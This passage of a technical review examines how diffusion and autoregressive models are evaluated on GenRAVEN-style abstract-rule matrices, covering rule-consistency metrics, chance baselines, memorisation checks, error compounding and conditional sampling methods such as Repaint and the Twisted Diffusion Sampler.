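The wrong panel scores 238 times better than the correct one on squared difference. Requiring an exact match would be no better, because a perfect solver that picked freely among the 4.6 × 10¹⁶ correct panels would almost never produce the reference and would score zero.

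When several panels are correct, the prediction that minimises expected squared error is their average, weighted by how likely each is to be the reference. If one object could be in any of nine places, this average shows nine faint objects, which nobody would accept as an answer. Yet a solver that picks a correct panel at random with those same probabilities has exactly twice the expected squared error of the average. *Raven's Progressive Matrices Completion with Latent Gaussian Process Priors* scores its model by mean squared error over predicted panels, so its result combines picture quality, rule-following and luck in matching whatever the rule left open.

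Comparing internal representations instead of pixels can reduce the problem. Two drawings with two triangles each may have few pixels in common but still have similar codes for number and shape. RAISE, a model introduced by Shi and colleagues in a 2024 paper, can be scored by which candidate is nearest to its answer. On RAVEN matrices with one central object, it scored 99.2% with internal representations and 95.2% with pixels. On the three-by-three layout, where many more details can vary, the scores were 77.7% and 38.1%. The model by Pekar and colleagues gained only about two points on RAVEN from the same change. However, the comparison relies on the representation learned by the network being tested.

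Having several right answers also seems to make the rules harder to learn, and scores alone can't separate this effect from that of marking correct panels wrong because they differ from the reference. Shi and colleagues made versions of the grid layouts in which objects no longer varied in the attributes without rules. On the two-by-two layout, a standard transformer's score on RAVEN rose from 14.7% to 73.3%. They attribute such gains to training, since a network that never sees distractors otherwise has to learn the rule from examples with many possible solutions. But the change also leaves fewer correct panels that differ from the reference, which would raise the score even if the network had learned nothing more.

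Comparing a generated answer with a single reference works well if only one answer is correct. Sinha and colleagues matched each generated picture to the nearest of all 100 pictures in their experiment. Their puzzles had one right answer and the 100 pictures were the only possible ones, so the matching mainly had to identify which picture an imprecise output represented.

### Checking the rule itself

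In GenRAVEN, a program can test each row against every rule, because the matrices consist of integers and the 40 rules are listed explicitly. GenRAVEN therefore needs neither candidate answers nor a reference panel.

Let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the sets of rules that the three rows satisfy. Wang and colleagues use three measures:

- A row is valid if its set contains at least one rule.
- C2 is the share of matrices in which two rows have a rule in common.
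- C3 is the share in which all three rows have a rule in common, so that S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃ isn't empty.

The table shows how this works for four possible completions of the worked matrix. As before, each entry gives the object's place, then its shape, size and colour.

| Third panel of row 3 | Sizes in row 3 | Rule that row 3 satisfies | Row valid? | Same rule in all rows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: (0, 5, 3) | 2, 3, 5 | addition on size | yes | yes |
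| 5: (6, 4, 9) | 2, 3, 4 | progression by +1 on size | yes | no |
| 5: (1, 8, 9) | 2, 3, 8 | AND on shape | yes | no |
| 5: (6, 8, 9) | 2, 3, 8 | none | no | no |

The panel in the top row of the table passes, even though it scored poorly on squared difference. The other three panels fail, although two rows in each matrix still share a rule.

Row 3 follows AND on shape only by accident, because its first two panels both contain shape 1 and the new panel happens to contain only that shape. Such an accident makes a row valid but doesn't make a completed panel correct. In panel completion, the program that generates the two complete rows rejects accidental second rules, so all three rows can share a rule only if the new panel follows the intended one. When the network generates all three rows from scratch, accidental rules aren't rejected, and any rule the rows share counts.

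C3 doesn't measure variety or novelty. A network that produced the same training matrix every time would score 100%, so C3 needs a separate search for copies.

The checker also needs an exact description of what is in each panel. When the panels are pictures, the objects have to be identified first, and any mistakes in identifying them affect the score. Researchers have used substitutes for exact checking, such as AI judges and image-similarity scores, and the generator GenVP grades its own output. *GenPuzzle* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, at least treats a picture as an answer that can be wrong even if it looks plausible. In its maze puzzles, for example, a path can look convincing but cross a wall.

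### What chance produces

An earlier and shorter paper on GenRAVEN, *Do diffusion models generalize on abstract rules for reasoning?* (Wang, Shang and Sompolinsky, 2024), gives baselines for matrices filled with random values. The rows are valid 16.9% of the time, and 0.03% of the matrices have the same rule in all three rows.

One random row in six obeys a rule, probably mainly because of the number of objects. A random panel is very unlikely to contain several objects of identical size, but it always has a number of objects. If each panel is equally likely to have one to nine objects, there are 9³ = 729 possible sequences of three numbers. Of these, 101 (13.9%) satisfy a constant, progression or arithmetic rule, mostly through addition or subtraction. On the same assumption, all three rows would share a number rule in about 0.02% of matrices, close to the reported 0.03%.

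A network can beat the baseline for valid rows without learning any relation between panels. Suppose it learns to give all objects in a panel the same size, as in many training examples, but chooses each panel's size at random. With ten possible sizes, size would satisfy a rule by accident in 13.3% of rows. Including the rows where number satisfies a rule by accident, about 25% of rows would be valid. C3 would still be only about 0.06%, so it is a much safer sign of rule-following than the share of valid rows.

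The diffusion model in the shorter paper produced 73.9% valid rows. A natural question is how often all three rows would share a rule if the model made each row separately. A simple estimate needs four assumptions:

1. Each row is valid with probability 0.739, whether or not the others are.
2. A valid row satisfies exactly one rule.
3. All 40 rules are equally likely.
4. The rule in one row has no influence on the rules in the others.

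All three rows are then valid with probability 0.739³ ≈ 0.404. Given that, the second row has the same rule as the first with probability 1/40, and so does the third. This gives

C3 = 0.739³ × (1/40)² = 0.739³ / 1600 ≈ 0.00025, or 0.025%.

The actual figure was 55.1%, about 2,200 times higher. Under the same assumptions, at least two rows would share a rule in about 4% of matrices, so a match between two rows is much weaker evidence of coordination than a match across all three.

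The least realistic assumption is that all rules are equally likely. If some rules are more common, rows match by chance more often. For random matrices, where 16.9% of rows are valid, the formula predicts a C3 of 0.0003%, a hundred times too low, because the accidental matches fall mostly under a few number rules. A trained network could also favour certain rules. If it used only ten of them, equally often, its estimated C3 would rise from 0.025% to 0.4%.

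A bias towards certain rules cannot explain why 55.1% of matrices passed C3. Even if the network used the same rule in every valid row, a matrix would pass only if all three rows were valid. With 73.9% of rows valid overall, that would happen at most 40.4% of the time if rows were independent. The model must therefore have coordinated its rows. Valid rows were also concentrated in some matrices. Every row was valid in the matrices that passed C3, but only about 42% of rows were valid in the rest.

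Panel completion needs its own baselines. In the shorter paper, random panels were correct for 2.2% of puzzles with rules used in training and 3.5% of puzzles with held-out rules, but chance accuracy varies widely between rules. If all numbers from one to nine are equally likely, a random panel has the right number of objects one time in nine. For addition on size, a random panel would be correct about one time in 81, and most of those correct panels would have only one object. An accuracy of 5% would therefore be below chance on a number rule but about four times chance on this size rule.

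Random panels are also a very weak baseline. A program that copied the eighth panel into the empty space would solve every puzzle that has a constant rule. GenRAVEN has constant rules for shape, size, colour and number, so copying would score at least 10% on a test with equal numbers of puzzles for all 40 rules. The held-out group contains only five rules. One may be constant colour, which the shorter paper gives as an example of a relation that the model had to transfer to a new attribute. If it is, and each rule has the same number of puzzles, copying would score at least 20% on that group, nearly six times the published baseline.

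## Generating whole matrices from scratch

A network that generates a whole matrix has no context panels from which to infer a rule. It has to produce one row that obeys some rule and then two more rows that obey the same rule with new values. Wang and colleagues compared five types of network on this task.

### Five networks and one training set

The networks trained on GenRAVEN, with 4,000 matrices for each of 35 rules, or 140,000 in total.

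| Network | Family | Design |
|---|---|---|
| EDM | diffusion | mainly convolutional; processes the matrix as a 9-by-9 image at three resolutions |
| DiT | diffusion | a transformer, which lets every position draw information from every other |
| SiT | diffusion-type | the same transformer as DiT, but it learns the direction of travel along a straight path between noise and data |
| GPT2 | autoregressive | a transformer that predicts each position from the earlier ones |
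| Mamba | autoregressive | carries a running summary of the earlier positions |

Except for EDM, these networks process a matrix as 81 units, called tokens, one for each object or empty place. A second version of DiT, with one token per panel, trained much faster but produced less consistent matrices. Wang and colleagues rounded the diffusion models' outputs to the nearest integer.

The best diffusion-type model, SiT-S/1, reached a C3 (the share of generated matrices in which one rule held in all three rows) of 70.9%. The best autoregressive model, GPT2-M, reached 34.6%, although it had twice as many layers, each twice as wide. DiT also did better than GPT2 when the two had the same number of layers, width and number of training steps. Larger networks did better within the EDM, GPT2 and Mamba groups, but not within DiT or SiT. Mamba trained for a quarter as many steps as GPT2, so its results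 are weaker evidence about its design.

Some of these differences may come from the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a finished matrix. In the shorter paper by Wang and colleagues, DiT-S/1 had a C3 of 55.1%. SiT-S/1 has almost the same network, so its 16-point lead must come mostly from training or sampling. In *Can Continuous-Time Diffusion Models Generate and Solve Globally Constrained Discrete Problems?* (Drozdova, 2026), one diffusion model trained on completed Sudoku grids produced between 0.15% and 83.6% valid grids, depending on how it was sampled.

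One of Drozdova's samplers produced 25,000 grids, all valid but identical. In GenRAVEN, the consistent matrices were spread over many rules, so the diffusion models had not collapsed in this way.

### Which rules each family failed on

DiT-S rarely generated matrices in which AND, OR or XOR applied to the shapes, sizes or colours in a panel. GPT2-M did better on these rules but failed almost completely on rules about number and position, such as "one more object in each panel" and "objects only in places that are occupied in both earlier panels". It was also worse than DiT-S at progressions and arithmetic on shape, size and colour.

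The similarity between XOR and even-or-odd rules doesn't explain why the diffusion models also failed on AND and OR. All three relations may be difficult because they require the network to pool information over a whole panel. To apply AND to shape, the network has to detect whether a triangle appears anywhere in each of the first two panels. AND on position is simpler because each place in the third panel depends only on the same place in the first two. Wang and colleagues don't list logical rules on position among the diffusion models' failures, which fits this explanation.

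GPT2's failures on number and position may simply come from how the program draws each object's values. The network predicts an object's shape, size and colour with three separate outputs. If the program also draws the three values separately, as the description suggests, they can conflict over whether the place is empty. For example, if each output gives a 50% chance of "empty", the three draws match on this only 25% of the time (0.5³ + 0.5³). Such conflicts would most damage number and position rules, which depend on which places are full. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

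### Approximate and exact rules

Later work found a different limit on the rules that diffusion models learn. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) drew simple pictures of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. A coarse rule put the sun and the shadow on opposite sides of the pole. A fine rule required the centre of the sun, the top of the pole and the end of the shadow to lie on a straight line.

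A diffusion model trained on these pictures broke the coarse rule once in 2,000 samples. It followed the fine rule only roughly, with ten samples coming within 1% of the correct proportions. Three other tasks gave the same pattern. In one, the larger of two circles needed a radius √2 times the smaller one's. The models always drew circles of different sizes, but the ratio varied. The problem remained with more training pictures, higher resolution, and the DiT and SiT architectures.

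The 1% threshold is very strict for pictures 32 pixels wide, where an error of one pixel in a ten-pixel shadow is 10%. A better measure is how closely the samples followed the correct relationship overall. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the training pictures scored close to 1, the generated shadows 0.85 and the generated circles 0.57. Han and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell exact pictures from approximate ones and used it to steer the sampling, which raised the scores to 0.90 for shadows and 0.67 for circles. The classifier was right only 60% to 80% of the time, even on such simple pictures.

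These results are compatible with a C3 of 70.9% in GenRAVEN, because rounding removes small errors there. A size of 4.3 is rounded to 4 and is correct if the rule requires 4, whereas the error in a shadow that is 7% too long is not rounded away.

Han and colleagues also proved that a simple diffusion model keeps a constant error on a rule that links two parts of an image. But the network in the proof processes each part separately, so the theorem doesn't apply to DiT or SiT, whose attention layers pass information between parts.

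### The order of learning

The shorter paper by Wang and colleagues tracked how DiT-S/1 improved during training, using four criteria:

1. Each place holds either a possible object or the code for "empty".
2. The first two panels of a row could be the start of a row that follows a rule.
3. The complete row follows a rule.
4. All three rows follow the same rule.

The network met these criteria in the order listed. It learned what an object looks like first and agreement between rows last.

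Part of this order follows from the criteria, since rows can't share a rule until they follow one. The last curve will lag even after each curve is scaled to its own maximum. If rows are valid independently of each other, then when the share of valid rows reaches half its final value, the share of matrices with three valid rows reaches only an eighth of its own. The curves would therefore separate even if the network learned nothing new about agreement between rows.

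Better evidence comes from Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*. They used an artificial grammar in which one symbol expands into several others, level by level, until the result is a visible string. The higher a rule is in this hierarchy, the further apart the symbols it links. To learn each higher level, a diffusion model needed about m times as many examples, where m is the number of ways each symbol can expand. Models trained on an intermediate amount of data produced strings that were correct locally but didn't fit together as a whole. Favero and colleagues found a similar progression in diffusion models of text and photographs.

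Distance alone does not make a rule slow to learn. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on 36-cell images with a fixed number of white cells. This rule involves every cell, yet the models learned it in a few thousand steps, about as fast as the easiest even-or-odd rule, which links only two cells. Combining rules was harder. Within about 1,000 steps, a model learned to fill a 6-by-6 grid without repeating a number in any row. When the columns also had to avoid repeats, it got the rows right early and the columns much later. A column is no longer than a row, so distance cannot explain the delay. A GenRAVEN matrix also combines requirements, because each row must follow a rule and agree with the other two rows.

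### Checking for copies

Since a matrix copied from the training set also passes C3, Wang and colleagues searched the training set for exact copies of each generated matrix, row and panel. They ran the same search on a control set of another 4,000 matrices per rule that the networks had never seen. A network that has learned the true distribution will sometimes match a training panel by chance, but it should match the control set just as often, so only a higher match rate on the training set is evidence of memorisation.

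| | DiT-S | GPT2-M |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices found in the training set | 0% | 4.1% |
| Rows found in the training set | 0% | 14.9% |
| Panels found in the training set | 34.0% | 26.8% |

The zeros for DiT-S cover 800,000 matrices generated during training. Even when Wang and colleagues compared only one layer of a row, such as the sizes and their places, fewer than 1% of the rows matched. DiT-S's panels matched the control set about as often as the training set, so the 34.0% is not a sign of memorisation.

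This is unsurprising given the number of possible panels. A panel with one object can take only 6,300 forms, and the training set has 1.26 million panels. It probably contains nearly all the one-object panels, so any that a network generates will almost always match one of them. A panel with two objects can take 17.6 million forms.

Chance can't explain why 14.9% of the rows GPT2-M generated were in the training set, because three panels with one object each can be combined in 250 billion ways before any rule applies. The model's matches with the training set and the control set rose together until about 250,000 steps, then diverged as it increasingly memorised its training data.

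Diffusion models can also memorise if they train for long enough. In the 2026 study, Wang and colleagues fitted formulas for when copying begins. With N training examples, it began after about 35 × N^1.14 steps for a diffusion model and 2.1 × N^0.97 steps for an autoregressive model of similar size. For 140,000 examples, these give about 26 million and 200,000 steps. The formulas come from much simpler images and a different batch size, so they're only a rough guide. DiT and GPT2 trained for a million steps on GenRAVEN, which by these estimates is long enough for GPT2 to start copying but far too short for DiT.

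### What the copy check leaves open

An exact search misses near-copies. If a network reproduced a training matrix but changed the colour of one object in each row, no row would count as copied. McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, used a more sensitive check on Sudoku. Their diffusion model generated 1,000 grids, of which 869 were valid. They split the valid training grids into two random halves and counted how many cells differed between each generated grid and the nearest grid in the first half. Grids in the second half were almost the same distance from the first half as the generated grids were, and even the closest generated grid differed in 39 of its 81 cells, so the network was not making slightly altered copies. The same check could be run on GenRAVEN.

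A network could also build new matrices out of stored panels. Wang and colleagues found such recombination in their study of even-or-odd rules, where nearly all the correct groups of cells in new images had already appeared in training images. Any combination of correct groups makes a correct image in that task. In a Raven-style matrix, the rule links the panels, so three stored panels form a valid row only if the network picks ones that satisfy the rule together. Recombination can therefore explain where the panels come from, but not why one rule held in 55.1% or 70.9% of the matrices.

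The check also does not distinguish a network that has learned addition from one that has memorized a table of sums. Only 55 combinations of three sizes between 0 and 9 satisfy addition. The training set has 12,000 rows for this rule, so each combination appears about 200 times, with different shapes, colours and positions. A network could store all 55 and apply them to new arrangements without copying a row. To detect this, researchers would have to leave some combinations out of training and see whether the network still generates them.

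Such tables would be small for most of the rules that the diffusion models learned. Even AND on position needs only four entries for each place, because the place can be filled in both earlier panels, in neither, in only the first, or in only the second. AND on colour would need a much larger table. Ten colours can form about a thousand sets, so the first two panels can contain about a million pairs of sets, far more than the 12,000 training rows. The diffusion models failed on this kind of rule, as one would expect if they store tables, although the need to pool information over a panel would also explain the failure.

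### How much data the networks need

Wang and colleagues repeated the training with 400, 40,000 and 400,000 matrices per rule. With 400, the diffusion models failed at both generating consistent matrices and completing panels. With 4,000 or more, they improved at both tasks as the data grew, and the larger networks gained the most. A shortage of data may therefore explain why larger DiT and SiT networks did no better than smaller ones at 4,000 matrices per rule.

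GPT2 also failed at panel completion when trained on 400 matrices per rule, and improved with more. But when it generated whole matrices from scratch, C3 fell sharply as the training set grew, and fell faster for the small network than for the larger ones.

Wang and colleagues leave this decline unexplained. They also conclude that both families fail at both tasks with 400 matrices per rule, which is hard to square with a C3 that falls as data is added. Copying could reconcile the two findings, since it raises C3 without any rule learning. GPT2 trained for a million steps with 64 matrices in each, so a larger training set means fewer repetitions:

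| Matrices per rule | Training matrices | Times GPT2 sees each one |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14,000 | about 4,600 |
| 4,000 | 140,000 | about 460 |
| 40,000 | 1.4 million | about 46 |
| 400,000 | 14 million | about 5 |

A network that has seen each matrix 4,600 times may well reproduce many of them, but copying can't be the whole explanation. At 4,000 matrices per rule, exact copies made up at most 4.1 percentage points of GPT2-M's 34.6%, so losing them would not cause a large further drop. Wang and colleagues give copy rates only for that training set size.

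Diffusion models may resist copying because they train on each example with fresh noise every time, while autoregressive models train on the same sequence repeatedly. The 2026 study suggests this explanation for its results. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports a related advantage in language models, where diffusion made better use of repeated text when data was scarce and computing power plentiful. On GenRAVEN, this advantage was not enough for diffusion models to learn the rules from 400 examples each.

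### Do errors compound?

To explain GPT2's low consistency, Wang and colleagues point to an argument that the computer scientist Yann LeCun made about language models in 2023: small errors add up because the model can't go back and correct them. If each of the 81 tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a matrix without errors is

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44

while the chance of getting the nine tokens of a single panel right is

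0.99⁹ ≈ 0.91

The same error rate would therefore matter much more when the network generates a whole matrix than when it completes a panel. An early error may also make later ones more likely, because the network must continue from a sequence unlike those it trained on. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls this exposure bias.

Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation, but their figures allow a rough check. If every token had the same error rate, a C3 of 34.6% would imply a rate of about 1.3%, and GPT2-M would complete 89% of panels correctly, rather than the 62.4% it actually completed.

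The error rate can't be uniform across tokens, because the first two panels of a row can take many values, while the third has to make the rule work. Suppose GPT2-M gets each third panel right 62.4% of the time, matching its completion accuracy, regardless of what happened earlier. All three would then be right in 0.624³ ≈ 24% of matrices. The actual figure is 34.6%, so GPT2-M does no worse from scratch than its completion accuracy would suggest. Having to get three rows right instead of one is enough to explain the drop from 62.4%, without assuming that early errors cause later ones. The comparison is only approximate, since a network working from scratch can generate more matrices with the rules it handles best.

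*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes the same objection to LeCun's argument as it applies to language models, where a few key tokens carry most of the risk of error and context largely determines the rest. The even-or-odd experiments by Wang and colleagues show such key tokens directly. In each group of three cells, the first two are free and the third must make the number of black cells even. As an autoregressive model learned the rule, its predictions improved at the third cell of each group. More than 90% of the 36-cell images it went on to generate were entirely correct, so generating a sample in sequence does not in itself prevent consistency. However, these groups are independent of each other, whereas the second and third rows of a matrix depend on the first.

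Theory also gives reasons for doubt. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), earlier work proved that standard autoregressive training can avoid amplifying errors if the network can represent the true distribution. If it can't, errors may be amplified, and no efficient training method can reduce that amplification beyond a certain limit.

Diffusion models can change any part of the matrix until the end, which is the other half of the explanation for why they do better, but in practice they may not do so. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) tested standard diffusion models on hard Sudoku puzzles drawn with handwritten digits. The models solved only 8.3%, and larger networks did no better. The digits looked sharp, but the models settled on wrong ones early and kept them.

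It would be simple to test directly whether errors compound. If early errors cause later ones, GPT2's third rows should be valid less often than its first rows, and its later rows should improve when it starts from a correct first row. Wang and colleagues suggest trying beam search, which extends several partial matrices at once and drops the least likely ones. If that raised C3 substantially, at least some of the errors would come from the sampling rather than from what the network had learned.

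## Filling in a missing panel

Completing a matrix means sampling its ninth panel conditioned on the other eight. GPT2 and Mamba can do this without any additions, because the eight given panels are the first 72 of the 81 tokens and the network continues the sequence as it learned to do in training.

The same task is much harder for a diffusion model trained on whole matrices. DiT was trained only on matrices with the same amount of noise in every panel, never on eight clean panels and a noisy one, so it can't just start from the context panels and denoise the missing one.

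One exact method, though too slow to be practical, is to generate whole matrices until one happens to begin with the right eight panels, and keep its ninth. None of the 800,000 matrices that DiT-S generated during training contained any of the 420,000 rows in its training set, and this method requires a match to two particular rows and two panels of a third.

Calculating the conditional distribution directly is no easier. As Trippe, Yim and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion probabilistic modeling of protein backbones in 3D for the motif-scaffolding problem*, point out, a diffusion model defines the probability of a finished sample only through its denoising steps:

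p(x₀) = ∫ p(x_T) p(x_{T−1} | x_T) … p(x₀ | x₁) dx₁ … dx_T

Here x_T is pure noise, x₀ is the finished sample, and the integral covers every possible sequence of noisy samples in between. Nobody can compute this integral in practice, so researchers use samplers that steer the denoising towards the known values.

### Repaint

Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, designed a sampler for filling holes in photographs. It works with any trained diffusion model and a hole of any shape. Applied to a matrix, it goes like this:

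1. Fill all nine panels with noise.
2. Take the true values of the eight known panels and add fresh noise, slightly less than the matrix has now.
3. Apply one denoising step to the whole matrix, but keep the result only for the missing panel.
4. Combine the known panels from step 2 with the missing panel from step 3.
5. Add a little noise to the combined matrix and repeat steps 2 to 4 several times before moving on to a lower noise level.

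Leaving out a rescaling of the values, steps 2 to 4 amount to

x_{t−1} = m · (y + σ_{t−1} z) + (1 − m) · x′_{t−1}

where y holds the known values, z is random noise, σ_{t−1} is the new noise level, x′_{t−1} is the denoised matrix, and m is 1 in the known panels and 0 in the missing one.

Without step 5, the filled-in part tends to match its surroundings in texture but not in meaning. In one of Lugmayr and colleagues' examples, the sampler used fur to fill a hole in a picture of a dog. They attribute this to the sampler drawing the noisy known part without regard to what it has generated so far. The next denoising step can reduce the mismatch between the two parts, but then the sampler replaces the known part again. Late in the process, the steps are also too small to correct a serious mismatch. Going back and forth gives the network more chances to reconcile the parts, with little further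 benefit after about ten repetitions. It also takes longer. With the settings that *Score-based diffusion models for accurate crystal-structure inpainting and reconstruction of hydrogen positions* (2026) describes, Repaint needs 961 steps instead of 200.

Trippe and colleagues proved that the basic procedure, without step 5, would be inexact even with a perfect network, because overwriting the known part with noisy copies introduces an error. At each step, the sampler updates the missing part using one of these noisy copies, although it has the clean values throughout.

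The worked GenRAVEN matrix shows how this could go wrong. Its rows have sizes 1, 3, 4; 4, 2, 6; and 2, 3 and a gap. The rule is addition, so the answer is 5, but 4 would also fit the last row if sizes rose by one. While the noise is high, the network can't distinguish 1, 3, 4 from 2, 3, 4, and the missing panel may start to form at size 4. By the time the upper rows are clear enough to rule out that pattern, the remaining steps may be too small to change the panel. In a photograph, a comparable error might be a slightly wrong shade, which a viewer would probably accept.

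### The Twisted Diffusion Sampler

*Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS), which works on many candidates, called particles, at once. Each particle is a complete noisy matrix with its own version of all nine panels. The sampler repeatedly drops particles that seem unlikely to end up with the right context panels and duplicates the promising ones.

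The ideal measure of promise would be p(y | x_t), the probability that denoising the candidate x_t will produce the known panels y. With that measure, a single candidate would give an exact sample. But computing it means considering every way the denoising could continue. Wu and colleagues approximate it with one application of the network. They take the network's current estimate of the clean matrix, D(x_t), and compare its context panels with the true ones:

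g_t(x_t) = exp(−‖y − D(x_t)_known‖² / 2v_t)

where v_t is the variance of the noise at that stage. This is the twisting function that gives the sampler its name. If v_t is 1 and two candidates have squared errors of 2 and 6, their values are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, so the first counts about seven times as much as the second.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Start with K matrices of pure noise and give each the weight g_T(x_T).
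2. Draw K candidates from the current ones, with repeats allowed and with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Denoise each candidate by one step, with a nudge in the direction that increases g.
4. Give each candidate a new weight, and return to step 2 until no noise is left.

The new weight is

w_t = [ p(x_t | x_{t+1}) / q(x_t | x_{t+1}, y) ] × [ g_t(x_t) / g_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) ]

where p is the probability of the step in ordinary denoising and q is its probability with the nudge. The first fraction corrects for the nudge by giving less weight to steps that the nudge made more likely. The second gives more weight to candidates whose match with the context panels has improved.

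These weights make up for the roughness of g. Take one candidate's path from noise to finished matrix and multiply the probability that the sampler proposes this path by all its weights. Each q cancels, and so does every g except the last:

p(x_T) p(x_{T−1} | x_T) … p(x₀ | x₁) × g₀(x₀)

This leaves the probability that the unsteered model would produce this path, multiplied by how well the finished matrix matches the context panels. A poor approximation along the way therefore makes the sampler less efficient but doesn't bias the result when the number of candidates, K, is large. Wu and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the weighted candidates approach the exact conditional distribution as K grows. The simplest version allows a slight mismatch in the known panels at the end, and setting them to their true values in the last step removes it.

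"Exact" here means exact relative to the distribution the network has learned. If the network puts 40% of its conditional probability on wrong panels, an exact sampler will draw wrong panels 40% of the time.

In practice, K may have to be large. When Wu and colleagues filled in handwritten digits with half or three-quarters of the image missing, TDS beat plain overwriting, which gave the least recognisable digits of the methods compared. But with 64 candidates, the weights became so uneven in the final 20 steps that the sampler effectively relied on about one candidate. *Generative diffusion posterior sampling for informative likelihoods* (2025) reports a new twisting function that makes better use of the candidates, especially when the known values are unusual for the model.

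*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that no sampler of this kind can be fast in every case. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions f are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. If each sample is a random string s followed by f(s), a whole sample is easy to generate by picking s and computing f(s). Filling in s when only f(s) is known, however, requires inverting f. GenRAVEN is far from this worst case, since a short program can complete any matrix by trying all 40 rules. But the theorem shows that a model can generate whole samples well and still be of little help in completing them.

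### GenRAVEN's completion results

Wang and colleagues tested completion on 2,000 new matrices, 50 for each of the 40 rules, with the last panel removed. A completion counted as correct if the same rule then held in all three rows.

| Network | Sampler | Correct completions |
|---|---|---|
| DiT-S/1 | Repaint | 26.1% |
| DiT-S/1 | TDS | 45.2% |
| GPT2-M | one token at a time | 62.4% |

With one completion per matrix, chance variation in a test of this size is about one percentage point, so chance does not explain the differences. They reverse the from-scratch ranking, in which diffusion models were ahead.

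DiT-S/1's scores include the five rules held out of training. The shorter paper by Wang and colleagues gives separate figures for the same type of network, 28.7% on training rules and 8.2% on held-out rules. These average 26.1% when weighted by the number of rules, so the two papers probably report the same result.

The first two rows of the table use the same network and weights, but changing the sampler raised the score by 19.1 points, more than the 17.2 points that still separate it from GPT2-M. With Repaint alone, DiT-S/1 would have seemed able to apply the rules to only about a quarter of the puzzles, when the network contained enough information to solve at least 45%. A completion score measures the network and the sampler together, so a low score alone doesn't show which of them failed.

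Wang and colleagues suspect that better samplers would raise the score. They note that people usually judge filled-in photographs by eye or with a classifier, so rough samplers seem good enough, whereas a rule checker is much stricter. Their 45.2% is also hard to interpret because they don't state how many candidates TDS used. Repeating the test with increasing numbers of candidates would help, because if the score levelled off, the remaining errors would mostly come from the network rather than the sampler. A diffusion model could also be trained to complete the matrix with the eight panels as input, so that it needs no steering.

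A better sampler might not close the whole gap, however. Nine of the 40 rules apply AND, OR or XOR to shape, size or colour, and DiT-S rarely generated matrices with any of them. If it hasn't learned those rules, even perfect sampling would leave it at about 77.5% on completion. When generating from scratch, a network can avoid the rules it is bad at, but a completion test weights all 40 equally. A network that had mastered only half the rules could score 100% from scratch but would score little more than 50% at completion. This may partly explain why DiT-S/1 did worse at completion than from scratch, which surprised Wang and colleagues.

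The comparison between families has a further weakness, because GPT2-M is a much larger network than DiT-S/1. GPT2-S would be a closer match.

### Sampling or taking the likeliest token

It is also not entirely clear how GPT2-M produced its answers, because the main text of Wang and colleagues' paper gives a temperature of 1.0 for panel completion, but the appendix describes greedy sampling. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 1.0, the model draws each value with the probability the network gives it, while greedy sampling always takes the most likely value.

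Suppose that in the worked matrix the network gives size 5, the correct size, a probability of 60% and size 4 a probability of 40%. Sampling at temperature 1.0 would produce the right size 60% of the time, while greedy sampling would always produce it. The difference grows with the number of objects. If three objects all need size 5 and the network gives it a 90% probability each time, sampling at temperature 1.0 gets all three right in only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of cases, while greedy sampling always does. Greedy sampling always fails when the most likely value is wrong, so it helps most where a network has learned the rule but still gives wrong values substantial probability.

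TDS is meant to sample from the network's conditional distribution, which corresponds to a temperature of 1.0. If GPT2-M's 62.4% came from greedy sampling, that choice may explain part of its lead. The comparison with GPT2-M's from-scratch consistency of 34.6% would also be less informative, because that figure came from sampling at a temperature of 1.0.

### Do completion and generation share a mechanism?

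The networks tended to complete panels more accurately for rules they also generated more often. Across rules, Wang and colleagues found a correlation between completion accuracy and generation frequency of 0.843 for DiT-S/1 and 0.587 for GPT2-M, where 1 is a perfect correlation. By the squares of these correlations, generation frequency accounts for about 71% of the variation in accuracy between rules for DiT-S/1 and 34% for GPT2-M. They suggest that a similar mechanism may underlie both abilities.

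That is plausible for DiT-S/1, since the same denoising network performs both tasks. But some of the correlation has a simpler cause. The paper's p-values fit a calculation over all 40 rules, so the correlation must include the five held out of training. As expected, DiT-S did not generate consistent matrices with those five rules, and DiT-S/1 seldom completed matrices that used them. These five points strengthen the correlation whatever the mechanism. A correlation over the 35 training rules alone would be more informative.

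In GPT2-M, the two tasks share a mechanism however well their results correlate, because the network predicts the last nine tokens the same way whether it is completing a matrix or generating one from scratch. The weaker correlation probably reflects what comes before those tokens. How often a rule appears in matrices generated from scratch depends on how often the network starts a matrix with that rule, as well as on whether it can finish one. It could be excellent at completing progressions on size and still rarely begin one. Copied rows also add to the from-scratch figures, and GPT2-M produced many of those.

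### Moving the gap

In all these tests the missing panel was at the bottom right. This is the best place for a model that works from left to right and top to bottom, because the model processes every other panel before it reaches the gap, and the rule determines the third panel of a row.

If the missing panel were at the end of the first row instead, the GenRAVEN puzzle would be the same, because the program joins rows in random order. A diffusion model with Repaint or TDS could still use the other eight panels, but GPT2 could use only the first two, which are never enough to determine the rule. A tester could solve this problem by moving the incomplete row to the bottom.

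A gap in the middle of a row is harder to get around. Put the second row of the worked matrix last, so that it reads 4, gap, 6. The middle size has to be 2, but a left-to-right model has to choose it before reaching the 6. If it has learned addition and sizes stop at 9, anything from 0 to 5 is possible, so it would be right about one time in six. The correct distribution also takes the last panel into account:

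p(x₈ | x₁, …, x₇, x₉) ∝ p(x₈ | x₁, …, x₇) × p(x₉ | x₁, …, x₈)

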